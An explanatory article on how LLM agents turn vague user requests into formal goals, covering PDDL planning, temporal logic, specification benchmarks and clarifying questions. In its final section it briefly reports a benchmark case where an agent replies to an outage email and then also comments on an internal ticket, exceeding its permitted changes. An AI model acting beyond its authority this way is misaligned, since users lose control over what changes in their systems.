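# How LLM agents turn ambiguous user requests into goals

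## Requests, states and goals

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, carries out tasks by operating other software. People use agents to write code, search files, manage calendars and answer email, and they give instructions in ordinary language. These instructions rarely describe the finished result. A user who forwards a message to an agent and writes "take care of this email" has an outcome in mind, but the words fit several outcomes. The agent needs a specific one before it can work out which steps to take or when to stop. Research on this problem takes much of its vocabulary from automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence much older than language models, in which a goal is an exact description of how things must be at the end.

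### Agents and their tools

Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gathered 211 definitions of "agent" from Twitter users before settling on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives almost the same definition.

The model receives the user's request together with a list of tools, which are functions it may call. It writes a call that names a tool and supplies the inputs. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then either writes another call or stops. Willison put "to achieve a goal" into the definition because the loop needs a stopping condition. A plain loop like this holds no separate record of the goal, so the model has only the user's words and the results of its earlier calls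 to work from.

In May 2026, Google (2026) gave outside developers a preview of the server that agents use to access its office software. Google's *MCP Reference* lists ten Gmail tools, which let an agent search and read threads, create and list drafts, and manage labels, but not send messages.

Planning theory describes a tool as an action with preconditions, which must hold before the action can run, and effects, which the action makes true. For example, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the drafting tool takes recipients, a subject and a body, plus the ID of the original message if the draft is a reply, and returns the new draft's ID. Knowing the original message's ID is therefore a precondition of drafting a reply, and the existence of a draft is an effect.

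Real tools rarely come with this information in a form that a program could reason about. Google writes its preconditions in prose, advising a search first if the thread's ID is uncertain. The Model Context Protocol, the standard that Google's server follows, has fields for a tool's name, description, input and output formats, and some optional annotations, but none for preconditions or effects. The nearest substitutes are four yes-or-no hints, which are not guaranteed to be true. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes destroy anything, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside its own environment (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

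Formal planning over such tools therefore requires writing the missing conditions by hand or inferring them. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) gives each tool a "contract" with a description, a set R of facts the tool requires, a set E of facts it produces, and optional entries for cost and risk.

### States, goals and plans

The contract simplifies an idea from robotics. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a planning program, built at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970, for a robot that moved among rooms and pushed boxes. The program represented the robot's world as a set of logical formulas, which might state that the robot is at location a, box B is at b and box C is at c. Each action had a precondition and two lists of changes. The robot could push a box from m to n only if both were at m. The action's delete list removed their old positions from the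 description, and its add list put in the new ones. The task "Get Boxes B and C to Location a" became the formula AT(B, a) ∧ AT(C, a), where ∧ means "and", and the program searched for a series of actions after which it could prove that formula.

The lists replaced the special axioms that an earlier system needed for everything an action left unchanged, for instance that boxes stay put when the robot walks. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), an earlier technical note on the same program, had already adopted the rule that an action's description lists only what the action changes and everything else stays the same. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), now the standard notation for planning programs, keeps the same notions of state, action and goal.

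A *symbolic state* describes a situation as a set of facts drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Weld and Fox teach the usual convention that any fact missing from the set counts as false. A *goal state* is a set of facts that must hold when the task is done. Despite its name, it normally describes only part of a situation, so many complete states can satisfy it. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) defines the goal set S_g as all the states that satisfy the goal g. In Nau's example, a robot that can carry one container at a time moves two containers among three loading docks, and the goal is for container c1 to be at dock d1. The robot may end up at any of the three docks, and the other container may end up at any dock or on the robot, so twelve sensible arrangements satisfy the goal.

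A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the final state satisfies the goal. Suresh Babu and Iyer work through the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM". The initial state is `{date, event_description, new_time}`, which lists the information the agent has, and the goal is `{event_updated}`. Updating an event requires its ID, which the state lacks, so the agent first searches the calendar. The search needs only information the agent already has, and it adds `event_id` to the state. The agent can then update the event, which adds `event_updated`. The program finds that the goal is now a subset of the state, g ⊆ s, and stops. The plan doesn't use the calendar's tools for creating and deleting events, although they concern the same subject.

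### The email example

Unlike the dentist request, "take care of this email" does not name its outcome. *GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) lists four candidate goals for it, each a goal state that the request could mean. The right-hand column of the table adds how each would appear in a Gmail account, which records a message's condition as a set of labels.

| Candidate goal | Facts that must hold | Mark in Gmail |
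|---|---|---|
| Email summarized | `{email_summarized}` | none |
| Reply drafted | `{draft_created}` | a new message labelled DRAFT |
| Reply sent | `{email_sent}` | a new message labelled SENT |
| Email archived | `{email_archived}` | the label INBOX is gone |

The list is not exhaustive: the user might equally want the agent to delete the message or flag it for later.

Gmail's labels are close to a symbolic state, but they match the four goals unevenly. A summary changes nothing in the mailbox, so a program that checked only labels could never confirm it. Archiving shows up only as a missing INBOX label, since *Archive, unarchive, mark read or unread, star or change Gmail message labels*, OpenWork Labs' manual page for a commercial connector, defines it as removing that label. Google documents that Gmail applies the DRAFT and SENT labels itself and that nobody can attach them by hand, so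 an agent cannot make `email_sent` true by relabelling a message. With Google's ten mail tools alone, it cannot make it true at all. The user may still want a reply sent, so what a request means is a separate question from what the agent can do.

### Which goals can hold together

Two candidate goals are incompatible when no possible state satisfies both. Suresh Babu and Shukla's readings of "handle my appointment" include updating the event and deleting it. If updating means moving the event to a new time, these goals are incompatible, because a deleted event cannot also be in the calendar at the new time. Summarizing an email and archiving it are compatible, because the summary can exist wherever the email is stored.

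A person can see this easily, but a program can detect it only if the notation can express it. In Suresh Babu and Iyer's scheme, facts are added to the state but never removed. After each action, the new state is s ∪ E, the old facts plus those the action produced. An agent that moved an appointment and then deleted it would end with both `event_updated` and `event_deleted` in its state, and the subset check would pass for either goal. The state records what has happened rather than what is on the calendar now. This does little harm when a program has one goal and needs only the next tool, which is the job the scheme was built for, but it becomes a problem when a program has to compare goals.

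Classical planning has two ways to rule out contradictory states. Fikes and Nilsson used a delete list, and they could also include a general rule that an object in one place is not in a different place. Nau's notation gives each state variable only one value at a time. If the appointment's time is a state variable that can have the value "none", then "moved to 4 PM" and "deleted" assign it different values and cannot both hold. The values of different variables can still contradict each other, as when a container's location is the robot while the robot's cargo is empty. Nau defines the starting state and the actions so that no plan reaches such a state.

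Even when candidate goals are compatible, an agent cannot safely resolve the ambiguity by achieving all of them. One state can contain both `email_summarized` and `email_sent`, but a user who wanted a summary in order to decide whether to reply would object strongly to finding that a reply had been sent. The goal `{email_summarized}` does not rule that out, because a goal state lists only what must hold and leaves everything else open.

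Nau's goals may include negative facts, so a designer could write `{email_summarized, ¬email_sent}`, where ¬ means "not". Suresh Babu and Shukla's goals are sets of facts that must be present, so they cannot express a prohibition. Even when the notation allows negative facts, someone has to anticipate the unwanted effect. Whether a goal rules out sending the email also depends on how each fact is defined. `draft_created` is compatible with `email_sent` if it means that the agent wrote a draft at some point, but sending the draft makes it false if it means that a draft is waiting for the user to review.

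### Ambiguity and missing information

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a request can leave the goal open. An *ambiguous* request has several valid readings, each leading to a different result that could be complete. An *underspecified* request lacks information that anyone would need to do the task correctly.

Symbolic states make the difference between ambiguity and underspecification fairly concrete. An ambiguous request has more than one candidate goal. An underspecified request may have only one, but its plan needs a fact that is missing from the state and that no tool can supply. The dentist request omits the event's ID, which is harmless because a calendar search finds it. Without "to 4 PM", the request would be underspecified, because only the user knows the intended time and no calendar search can return it.

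Pu and colleagues sort missing information into four kinds:

- **Goal.** The agent cannot tell what to produce or what counts as finished. "Write the summary" leaves open which summary, for whom and at what length.
- **Constraint.** The agent knows what to do but lacks a limit, threshold or rule. "Book a reasonable flight" gives no budget.
- **Input.** The agent does not know which file, data source or system to use. "Use the latest dataset" leaves open which dataset that is and where to find it.
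- **Context.** The agent lacks background that the user takes for granted. "Send the report to the team" assumes that it knows which team, and whether to use email or chat.

The four kinds come from a study of 33 office tasks that noted which missing details made agents fail or act differently from one another. They were later used to build experiments. The list therefore covers only the problems found in one sort of work, and the boundaries between the kinds are not sharp. For example, a missing recipient counts as context here but could also be called an input.

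The line between ambiguity and underspecification is also blurry. Pu and colleagues name vague action verbs as a sign of a missing goal, and "take care of" is surely vague. A workable test is to call a request ambiguous if the agent could complete each reading with what it has, and underspecified if it could not. "Accept the invitation in this email" is underspecified when the email offers two dates, because the goal is clear but the date is missing. "Take care of this email" can be both if one of its readings is a reply that depends on a decision only the user can make.

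Some requests omit part of what the user wants without showing that anything is missing. If a user means "find all users between 18 and 34" but types "find all users", the agent receives a complete, clear request for the wrong thing.

### From request to action

Suresh Babu and Shukla have the agent choose a goal before it chooses tools, because good planning cannot repair a bad goal. If the user wanted a reply but the agent starts from the goal `{email_archived}`, it can execute every step correctly and still archive the message. They call this failure wrong-goal execution. The order of work, with the planning written out, is as follows.

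1. The agent translates the request into one or more candidate goals, using the same vocabulary of facts as the tool contracts.
2. It gives each candidate a weight according to how well it fits the request and the situation.
3. It checks whether one candidate stands clear of the others, and whether the information that its plan needs is available.
4. If not, it decides whether to put a question to the user. An answer adds facts to the state, and the agent then weighs the candidates again or goes straight on with the goal that the answer has settled.
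5. Once it has accepted a goal, it plans, calls a tool, updates the state with the result, and repeats this until the goal's facts hold.

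## Translating a request into a formal goal

Goal formalization turns the user's sentence into facts that a program can check. Planning specialists used to do this by hand. A language model can now draft the goal in seconds. A parser can then check the draft for syntax errors, and a planning program can check whether any series of actions reaches the goal. A goal can pass both checks and still be wrong, because neither program has a record of what the user wanted.

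### From a sentence to PDDL

The model needs the user's sentence, the vocabulary of facts and actions, and a list of the objects that exist. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) print their full prompt for this translation in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*. They work at Filuta AI, which tests video games with planning programs, and the requests describe what a test should achieve. The prompt asks for only a PDDL goal, in as few expressions as possible. If the vocabulary or the objects cannot express the request, or if the request is too ambiguous, the model should reply "Goal cannot be expressed" with a short reason.

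An earlier version of the prompt also contained the current state, but Balyo and his co-authors removed it because accuracy fell when the file was long. Without the state, a model given only a list of messages cannot tell which are unread or which came from the user's landlord.

An email request shows the rest of the process. Suppose the user writes "Draft a reply to Priya's email and archive the original." A designer has already described the mail tools in a PDDL domain file:

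```
(define (domain mail)
  (:requirements :strips :typing :negative-preconditions)
  (:types message person)
  (:predicates
    (from ?m - message ?p - person)
    (in-inbox ?m - message)
    (id-known ?m - message)
    (reply-drafted ?m - message))
  (:action find
    :parameters (?m - message)
    :effect (id-known ?m))
  (:action draft-reply
    :parameters (?m - message)
    :precondition (id-known ?m)
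    :effect (reply-drafted ?m))
  (:action archive
    :parameters (?m - message)
    :precondition (and (id-known ?m) (in-inbox ?m))
    :effect (not (in-inbox ?m))))
```

Names with a question mark are placeholders for objects. A `not` in an effect removes a fact, which was the job of the delete list in STRIPS. A separate problem file holds the current situation, which ordinary software can read from the mailbox, and the goal, which the model writes:

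```
(define (problem priya)
  (:domain mail)
  (:objects m1 m2 - message priya tom - person)
  (:init (from m1 priya) (from m2 tom)
         (in-inbox m1) (in-inbox m2))
  (:goal (and (reply-drafted m1)
              (not (in-inbox m1)))))
```

To write the goal, the model has to identify both "Priya's email" and "the original" as `m1`, and represent archiving as the absence of a fact. The parser then checks the goal's form. It would reject `(reply-drafted priya)` because Priya is not a message, and `(answered m1)` because the domain contains no such fact. The planner then finds a series of actions that achieves the goal: find `m1`, draft the reply, and archive the message. If the model had written `(from m1 tom)`, the planner would have reported that no plan exists, because no action changes a message's sender.

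Both programs would accept `(reply-drafted m2)`, which answers Tom. They would also accept a goal missing its second line, which would leave Priya's message in the inbox.

### Sending errors back for repair

When a check fails, the error message can go back to the model. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this loop. A validator checks syntax, names and types, and then Fast Downward, a widely used planning program, tries to solve the problem. If either step fails, the system turns the error log into instructions for a small edit, and the model tries again, up to five times. Here the model writes the whole problem file, including the starting facts. A typical repair adds a missing road between two towns in a delivery problem.

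The researchers tested four small open models on 1,000 problems. For Llama 3.1-8B, training on examples of the task raised the planner's success rate from 9.7% to 80.1%, and repair added another 0.6 points. In all four models, repair raised the planner's success rate more than it raised the overlap between the model's facts and the reference file's. The difference between the two gains was largest for GPT-OSS-20B, which the training had made worse. Repair raised its planner success rate from 29.7% to 37.6%, about the same as before training, but raised the overlap only from 29.2% to 31.5%, still below the 39.9% measured before training.

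That pattern fits the loop's stopping rule, which ends repairs as soon as the planner can solve the file. Suppose Priya's correspondent had asked the agent to send the reply. The model writes `(reply-sent m1)`, the parser reports an unknown fact, and the model changes the goal to `(reply-drafted m1)`. The planner can now solve the file, but the goal is to draft the reply rather than send it. Jiang and colleagues instruct the model to preserve the task's meaning, but the loop doesn't check whether it has. Their benchmark would rarely cause this error, because they generated each description from the PDDL file with fixed templates, so the text spells out every object and fact.

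### When an end state is not enough

"Back up the folder before you delete it" specifies two results and an order. A PDDL goal can express the results as `(and (backed-up reports) (deleted reports))`. The copying action often enforces the order because it requires a folder that still exists. But many storage services keep deleted folders in the trash for a while, and an agent that can copy a folder from there may delete first and back up second. Both orders end in the same state, so no description of that state can distinguish them, even though the order would matter a great deal to a user who wanted the backup in case something went wrong.

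Linear temporal logic (LTL) places conditions on the whole sequence of states. Its main operators are X (in the next state), F (now or at some later point), G (always) and U (until). The folder request becomes (¬deleted U backed_up) ∧ F deleted, which means that the folder is not deleted until a backup exists, and that it is deleted at some point.

The word "before" is easy to translate too loosely. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists common pairs of sentences and formulas from academic benchmarks. One of them translates "Swing by landmark 1 before ending up in the red room" as F(landmark 1 ∧ F red). The same pattern gives F(backed_up ∧ F deleted) for the folder. An agent that deletes the folder first and backs it up later satisfies this formula, because the folder is still deleted when the backup appears, and F includes the present moment.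 A robot that crosses the red room early has probably done no harm, but the user wanted to prevent the folder from being deleted before it was backed up.

PDDL3, a 2005 extension of PDDL, offers a fixed set of such patterns inside the planning notation. It also allows soft preferences, which a plan may violate at a penalty the designer sets. "Preferably on the external drive" could be a preference, while the order of backup and deletion stays a hard constraint. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds clock times and measured quantities to temporal logic. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for machine requirements, such as that a car's engine speed must drop below a limit within four seconds of the car passing a certain speed.

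Programmers can specify what code should do in several ways, which *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a research proposal from Microsoft, orders from partial to complete. A test gives the right output for one input. A contract states conditions that must hold before and after a piece of code runs, and the program can check them as it runs. A logical specification covers every possible input, and a verifier program tries to prove that the code meets it. Specifications written in some special-purpose languages are complete enough for software to generate the code from them.

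A reward function gives each step a number, and the agent tries to get the highest total. It can express how much better one result is than another, which a plain goal cannot. However, someone has to choose the numbers, and a prohibition becomes a penalty that a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh.

| Notation | What it describes | The folder request |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL goal | Facts at the end | `(and (backed-up reports) (deleted reports))`; either order passes |
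| PDDL3 | Facts at the end and along the way, plus preferences | The same goal with `(sometime-before (deleted reports) (backed-up reports))` |
| LTL | The order of states, without clock times | (¬deleted U backed_up) ∧ F deleted |
| STL | Order, clock times and quantities | The same, with a deadline such as F[0,3600] deleted, in seconds |
| Test | One case | Run the agent on a sample folder and compare the times of the two actions in its log |
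| Contract | Conditions on a piece of code | `delete(folder)` requires `backed_up(folder)` |
| Reward function | A number for each step | Minus 100 for deleting without a backup, plus 10 for finishing |

The contract can also go into a PDDL domain as an extra precondition of the delete action. This enforces copying before deletion without changing the goal, but it applies to every folder, including those the user would happily delete without a copy.

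A notation that suits a request helps little if models write it badly. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added a one-sentence constraint to each problem in two standard planning exercises, stacking blocks and searching a house for a coin. One constraint required the yellow block to move immediately after the red one. The models wrote complete planning files in PDDL or PDDL3, or expressed the problem in LTL or as code for a constraint solver. A validator then checked each resulting plan against a reference model of the exercise.

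The extra sentence often halved the share of correct plans, and even the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, fell by around 30%. PDDL3 did consistently worse than ordinary PDDL, and did worst on constraints about what must hold throughout the plan, which it was designed to express. Models made more syntax errors in PDDL3, and Huang and colleagues suspect the models had seen too little of it in training. When the models could revise their files after error messages, the remaining mistakes were mainly in meaning. For a request like the folder one, a designer may therefore do better to add the extra precondition in plain PDDL than to use PDDL3, even though PDDL3 fits the request better in theory.

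### How often models write the right goal

In 2023, how accurately a model translated a request into a formal goal depended heavily on how much the request left to work out. *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested two GPT-3.5 models by giving them a PDDL description of a situation, one worked example and an instruction. When the instruction spelled out the result, about 99% of the block-stacking goals and all of the household goals were correct. The model also succeeded in all 20 trials of "Set the table for two persons", although it had to infer that plates and cutlery were needed.

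But the model had trouble with commands like "Put the pen into the box that has three books". In 100 trials, it chose the right box 74 times, compared with 96 when the box held two books. When asked directly which box held three books, the model answered correctly in about 91% of the cases where its translation had succeeded and about 54% of those where it had failed. Many of the wrong goals therefore arose because the model misread the situation before it wrote any PDDL.

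Some errors came from copying the order of facts in the worked example. When the instruction listed the blocks of a stack from top to bottom but the example listed its facts from the bottom up, only 30% of the goals were right. Reversing the example's facts raised the figure to 78%. Other goals were technically defensible but odd. When asked to put one book next to another, the model moved both to a new place unless the instruction forbade it. When asked to put two oranges on the table in a house that had none, it wrote a goal for `Orange_1` and `Orange_2`, which did not exist. The parser reported errors in at most 2% of the goals in any block-stacking set, although 76% of the goals in the worst set violated the instruction.

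GPT-3.5 is an old model, so its 74% is not a current figure. The study by Balyo and his co-authors appeared in September 2026 but tested six models from mid-2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Employees of the company wrote 90 requests, more than half of which came from people who had never used PDDL and had not seen the vocabulary. Half of the requests had a correct PDDL goal. A PDDL expert reviewed every goal that did not exactly match a reference answer.

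All six models got between 92% and 96% of the requests right, and there was one syntax error in the entire experiment. Each model wrote goals for two to four of the 45 requests it should have declined, and these made up about half or more of its errors. These requests included harvesting 10,000 resources within 20 minutes, a time limit the notation could not express because it had no clock, and building "an army of 5 tanks", which the researchers had made ambiguous on purpose. An earlier prompt had produced many more such goals, but the rate fell after the researchers listed the reasons a request might be inexpressible.

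The 92% to 96% result needs qualifying. About a third of the expressible requests name each object and its final condition, such as which car should park at which curb, which leaves little to interpret. "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" counts as expressible, although a PDDL goal can specify the amount but not the speed. A request like the one about three books could not have appeared in the test, because the prompt leaves out the current state. A current model would very likely get that request right, but these results don't show that.

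Translating requests into temporal logic has been harder. Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4o to translate 112 requirements from two aerospace systems without giving it any examples, and it got 49 (44%) right. It found 98.5% of the basic facts the formulas needed but made mistakes in combining them. In one case, it translated "unless" as "and not", when the requirement meant that a calculation must continue until something else happens. In their own method, a language model breaks each requirement into a tree of conditions, and fixed rules assemble the tree into a formula. This method got 88.4% right.

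Newer models do better without such help. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. First-try success ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The two sets of requirements differ, and the later prompt included two examples, so the improvement over GPT-4o is not all due to the models. Success also varied more between requirements than between models. All 30 formulas for one long requirement about redialling a failed connection were correct, because its wording followed the logic closely. Only 17% were correct for a short requirement that allowed a manual override except under two conditions.

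### Specifications for programs

Coding agents face a harder version of this problem because a specification has to cover every input a program might receive. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) presents 581 tasks built from problems on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The agent reads a problem and writes two conditions in Verus, a system for proving that Rust programs are correct. One condition defines the valid inputs, and the other defines the correct outputs for each valid input.

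They illustrate what can go wrong with a simple search: given a sorted list, return the position of the first occurrence of a number, or −1 if it is absent. Here are four specifications that look reasonable and are wrong:

- One requires every number to be larger than the one before it, so it rejects a valid list with repeats.
- One checks only the length of the list, so it accepts an unsorted list.
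- One demands a position where the number stands, so it rejects the correct answer −1.
- One accepts any position where the number stands, so it accepts the third occurrence as readily as the first.

A specification that is too loose is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because the verifier will certify a wrong program as correct. An overly strict specification blocks correct programs, which somebody will probably notice.

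To find such errors, Agarwal and colleagues made the specifications executable and ran them on hidden test cases. Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that human competitors wrote to break each other's solutions. Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, and much of their trouble was with Verus syntax. Without the tests for overly loose specifications, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6%.

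Difficulty solving the underlying problems explains only some of these specification errors. The researchers picked 187 problems that GPT-5.3 Codex had specified wrongly and on which they could test ordinary code fairly. The same model solved 153 of them in Python, so it could usually write a working program even when it had failed to specify correctly what the program should do.

All of these models now have successors, which probably have higher success rates. The types of error are likely to change more slowly, since they have appeared in every notation and model generation tested so far.

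### Why only the user can settle it

A parser compares a goal with the vocabulary, and a planner compares it with the available actions, but neither compares it with what the user wanted, so a small logical error can pass both checks. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, one requirement allowed manual override except under two conditions. One of the failed formulas, written by GPT 5-mini, permits override when neither condition holds but doesn't forbid it when either does, so a system that always permits override satisfies it. The same error would turn "archive anything except invoices" into permission to archive the invoices too.

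Programs can help find goals that are wrong on any sensible reading of the request. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and it forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated check compared it with altered outputs and found that an empty list always satisfied it, because it didn't require the result to include the common elements. The check had to start from examples of correct output, which people had supplied. Codeforces can supply such examples because its problem setters decide in advance what counts as a correct answer, but nobody has done this for a newly arrived email.

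Other errors come from choosing the wrong reading when more than one is sound. "Remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 can mean keeping one 2 or dropping both. Lahiri gives a precise condition for dropping both, and a condition for keeping one would be just as easy to write. Checking either condition doesn't show which reading the user meant. In Lahiri's words, there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of right answers.

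Using a language model as the judge does not solve this problem. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex review 191 of its own specifications that their tests had proved wrong, and it approved 49 of them. It missed these errors even though it could check each specification against the full written problem statement. A model judging specifications of personal requests would have less information to check against.

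### Checking the goal with the user

Most users cannot read PDDL or temporal logic, so asking them to approve the formal goal would achieve little. Researchers have instead tried showing them examples, explaining the formula in words, and asking about the unclear parts of the request.

Lahiri reports on TiCoder, which uses tests as examples. It generates several candidate programs for a request, looks for an input on which they give different outputs, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. For "Find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of cases in which they correctly judged whether the AI-written code was correct rose from 40% to 84%.

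That is a large effect, but the study was small, the tasks were short benchmark functions, and the participants knew how to read a test. The idea should carry over to other work, since a person can look at a preview of the changed mailbox and say whether it is right, but none of this evidence comes from such tasks. An example settles only the case it shows. A user who confirms that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] share [2, 3] hasn't specified how to handle repeated elements, so TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidate programs give different outputs. Lahiri points out that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for larger programs.

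Asking the model to explain its formula takes less work. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model add a short account of how its formula matched the requirement, and they recommend combining this with a tool that draws formulas as timelines. They found the explanations helpful when grading the harder formulas. They propose that people without training in logic could use the explanations to catch mistakes, but they did not test this. It may not work, because the model sees the requirement when it writes the explanation and can describe what the formula was supposed to mean even if the formula is wrong. Having the model translate the formula back into English without seeing the original sentence would be a fairer test.

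For ClarifySTL, Fang and colleagues trained a detector to find details missing from a requirement, such as a drop in a signal with no amount given, and the system asks the user to fill them in. Another detector looks for sentences with more than one reading. When it finds one, the system generates several formulas for the sentence, translates each back into English, and asks the user about the differences. A model then rewrites the requirement using the user's answers and translates it into signal temporal logic (STL).

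On two collections of requirements, the resulting formulas matched 67% and 71% of the reference symbols, compared with 53% and 57% for the best earlier system. On simulated signals, they agreed with the reference formula 83% and 85% of the time, up from 70% and 74%. But the users in this experiment were ten graduate students and researchers with at least three years of experience writing STL, so they knew which details a formula needs and could provide them. Someone who wants a room kept warm may not have a specific number in mind when the system asks for one.

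Fang and colleagues also ran five general-purpose models through the same two stages of questions without the trained detectors. Compared with translating directly, asking questions improved all five models' results on one collection but worsened them on the other. Poorly aimed questions are a likely cause, since these models were close to chance at telling ambiguous sentences from clear ones. GPT-4o classified 55% correctly, compared with 93% for the trained detector. However, the detector had an advantage because GPT-4o had generated the ambiguous sentences in both the detector's training and test data using the same method.

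The worked example in *ClarifySTL* also goes wrong after the user has answered every question. In the clarified sentence, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal x₂ must decrease by 0.5 for the 30 seconds after x₁ first does so. The final formula is F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5). It starts the 30 seconds at the beginning of the recording instead of when x₁ first exceeds 0.2, and it requires x₂ to be below 0.5 instead of falling by 0.5. The system translated the user-approved sentence into this formula without showing anyone the result. It already translates candidate formulas back into English to find ambiguities, and doing the same with the final formula would have given the user a chance to notice both mistakes.

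## What the translation assumes about the user

A user can approve a formal goal and still be disappointed when the agent achieves it exactly, because goal formalization relies on several assumptions about the user. The designer decides in advance which facts a goal can include. The planner receives one goal, keeps it until the end, and treats every fact outside it as free to change. If it has to choose between plans, it usually compares them by a single number. The procedure also depends on the user's words being accurate. These simplifications make planning possible, but each fails on some ordinary requests.

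### The vocabulary contains the goal

In the Priya example, the designer of the mail domain defined one fact for a drafted reply and another for a message in the inbox before any request arrived. Suppose the user writes, "Draft Priya a gentle reminder about the invoice." The nearest available goal is `(reply-drafted m1)`, which doesn't specify tone, so a curt demand for payment would satisfy it.

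Adding `(gentle ?m)` to the domain file takes one line, but deciding when it is true is hard. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the idea that AI systems should simply satisfy people's preferences, argues that evaluative words do not reduce to observable features. For instance, judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. Gentleness similarly depends on how well the two people know each other and how many reminders Priya has already had.

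Nobody seems to know how often users make requests that an agent's vocabulary can't express. The test set that Balyo and his co-authors used is poor evidence of the rate, because its even split between expressible and inexpressible requests was probably deliberate.

One fix is to have a language model judge what the vocabulary cannot express. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models can approximately interpret evaluative words, an ability designers could build into more structured models of how people decide. The agent could then plan for `(reply-drafted m1)` and have a model check the draft's tone. That check would be fallible, as it was in the Verus experiment, but a slightly wrong tone does little harm if the user reads the draft before it is sent.

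An agent can also translate the vague word into facts it has and show the user the result. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on how people and agents should interact, describes a hypothetical user at Columbia University who wants an "affordable and convenient" flight to the Washington area. The agent translates these words into price, time and airports, which are fields on a booking form, and asks whether a daytime flight under $400 from LaGuardia to the airport nearest the destination would suit. The user replies that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100.

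### The goal exists in advance and stays the same

Weighing candidate goals makes sense only if one of them is right. But the traveller who will accept JFK to save $100 may not have had that rule in mind before the agent mentioned airports. Long and Chilton point out that people may not know exactly what they want until they see what a system produces.

Psychologists have long had evidence that people form some preferences as they choose. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people compared two bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had been consulting an existing ranking, both methods should have produced the same order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite later work by Lichtenstein and Slovic when they argue that people construct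 preferences from reasons and values. A user could therefore rank two flights one way when an agent asks which they prefer, and the opposite way when it asks the most they would pay for each, without having made a mistake.

Users' changes of mind are easier to study than wishes they have not yet formed. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from tasks in a simulated online shop and in simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline. The benchmark represents the user's intention as a task type plus conditions, such as product attributes and a price limit. During the conversation, the simulated user may switch to a related intention without fully announcing the change. This can happen when the user's patience falls below a set level or when the agent asks about something the user could reconsider.

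With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the underlying model, an agent that never asked questions succeeded in 46% of shopping cases, 33% of retail cases and 29% of airline cases after the user changed their mind. The best method in each setting reached 53%, 62% and 41%, although the airline figures varied a good deal between runs. Agents that ask questions therefore adapt better when the user's goal changes, but they still often fail.

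Two features of the benchmark make it easier for agents than real use. Its simulated user always has a complete intention that a program can execute, so it may switch from one definite goal to another but is never undecided. Zhang and colleagues also let both triggers draw on the same limited supply of changes, so that an agent that asks more questions does not systematically face more changes. This makes the comparison between agents fair, but if questions prompt people to reconsider, an agent that asks a lot will see more changes in practice than in the test.

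The assumption of a fixed goal is roughly true for a short errand such as archiving Priya's email, because the user is unlikely to reconsider in the few seconds it takes. For longer work, the agent can treat the goal as provisional, start with steps it can undo, and show drafts early. Long and Chilton warn that if the agent remembers a trade-off the user accepted for one trip, it may become a default for later trips, where a shorter journey to the airport matters more. They suggest asking whether the user wants to keep it.

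### Whatever the user leaves out may change

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, the difficulty of having to state everything that should stay the same. The STRIPS rule about unmentioned facts dealt with the problem for actions, but it remains for goals. A user who asks for a reply to one email doesn't add that the calendar, the contacts and the other 3,000 messages should stay as they are.

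*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a benchmark of 201 office tasks, each with conditions for success and a separate list of permitted changes. In one task, the request is "Reply to the customer outage email", and the company also has an internal ticket about the outage. An agent that sends the reply and then comments on the ticket has achieved the goal but exceeded its authority.

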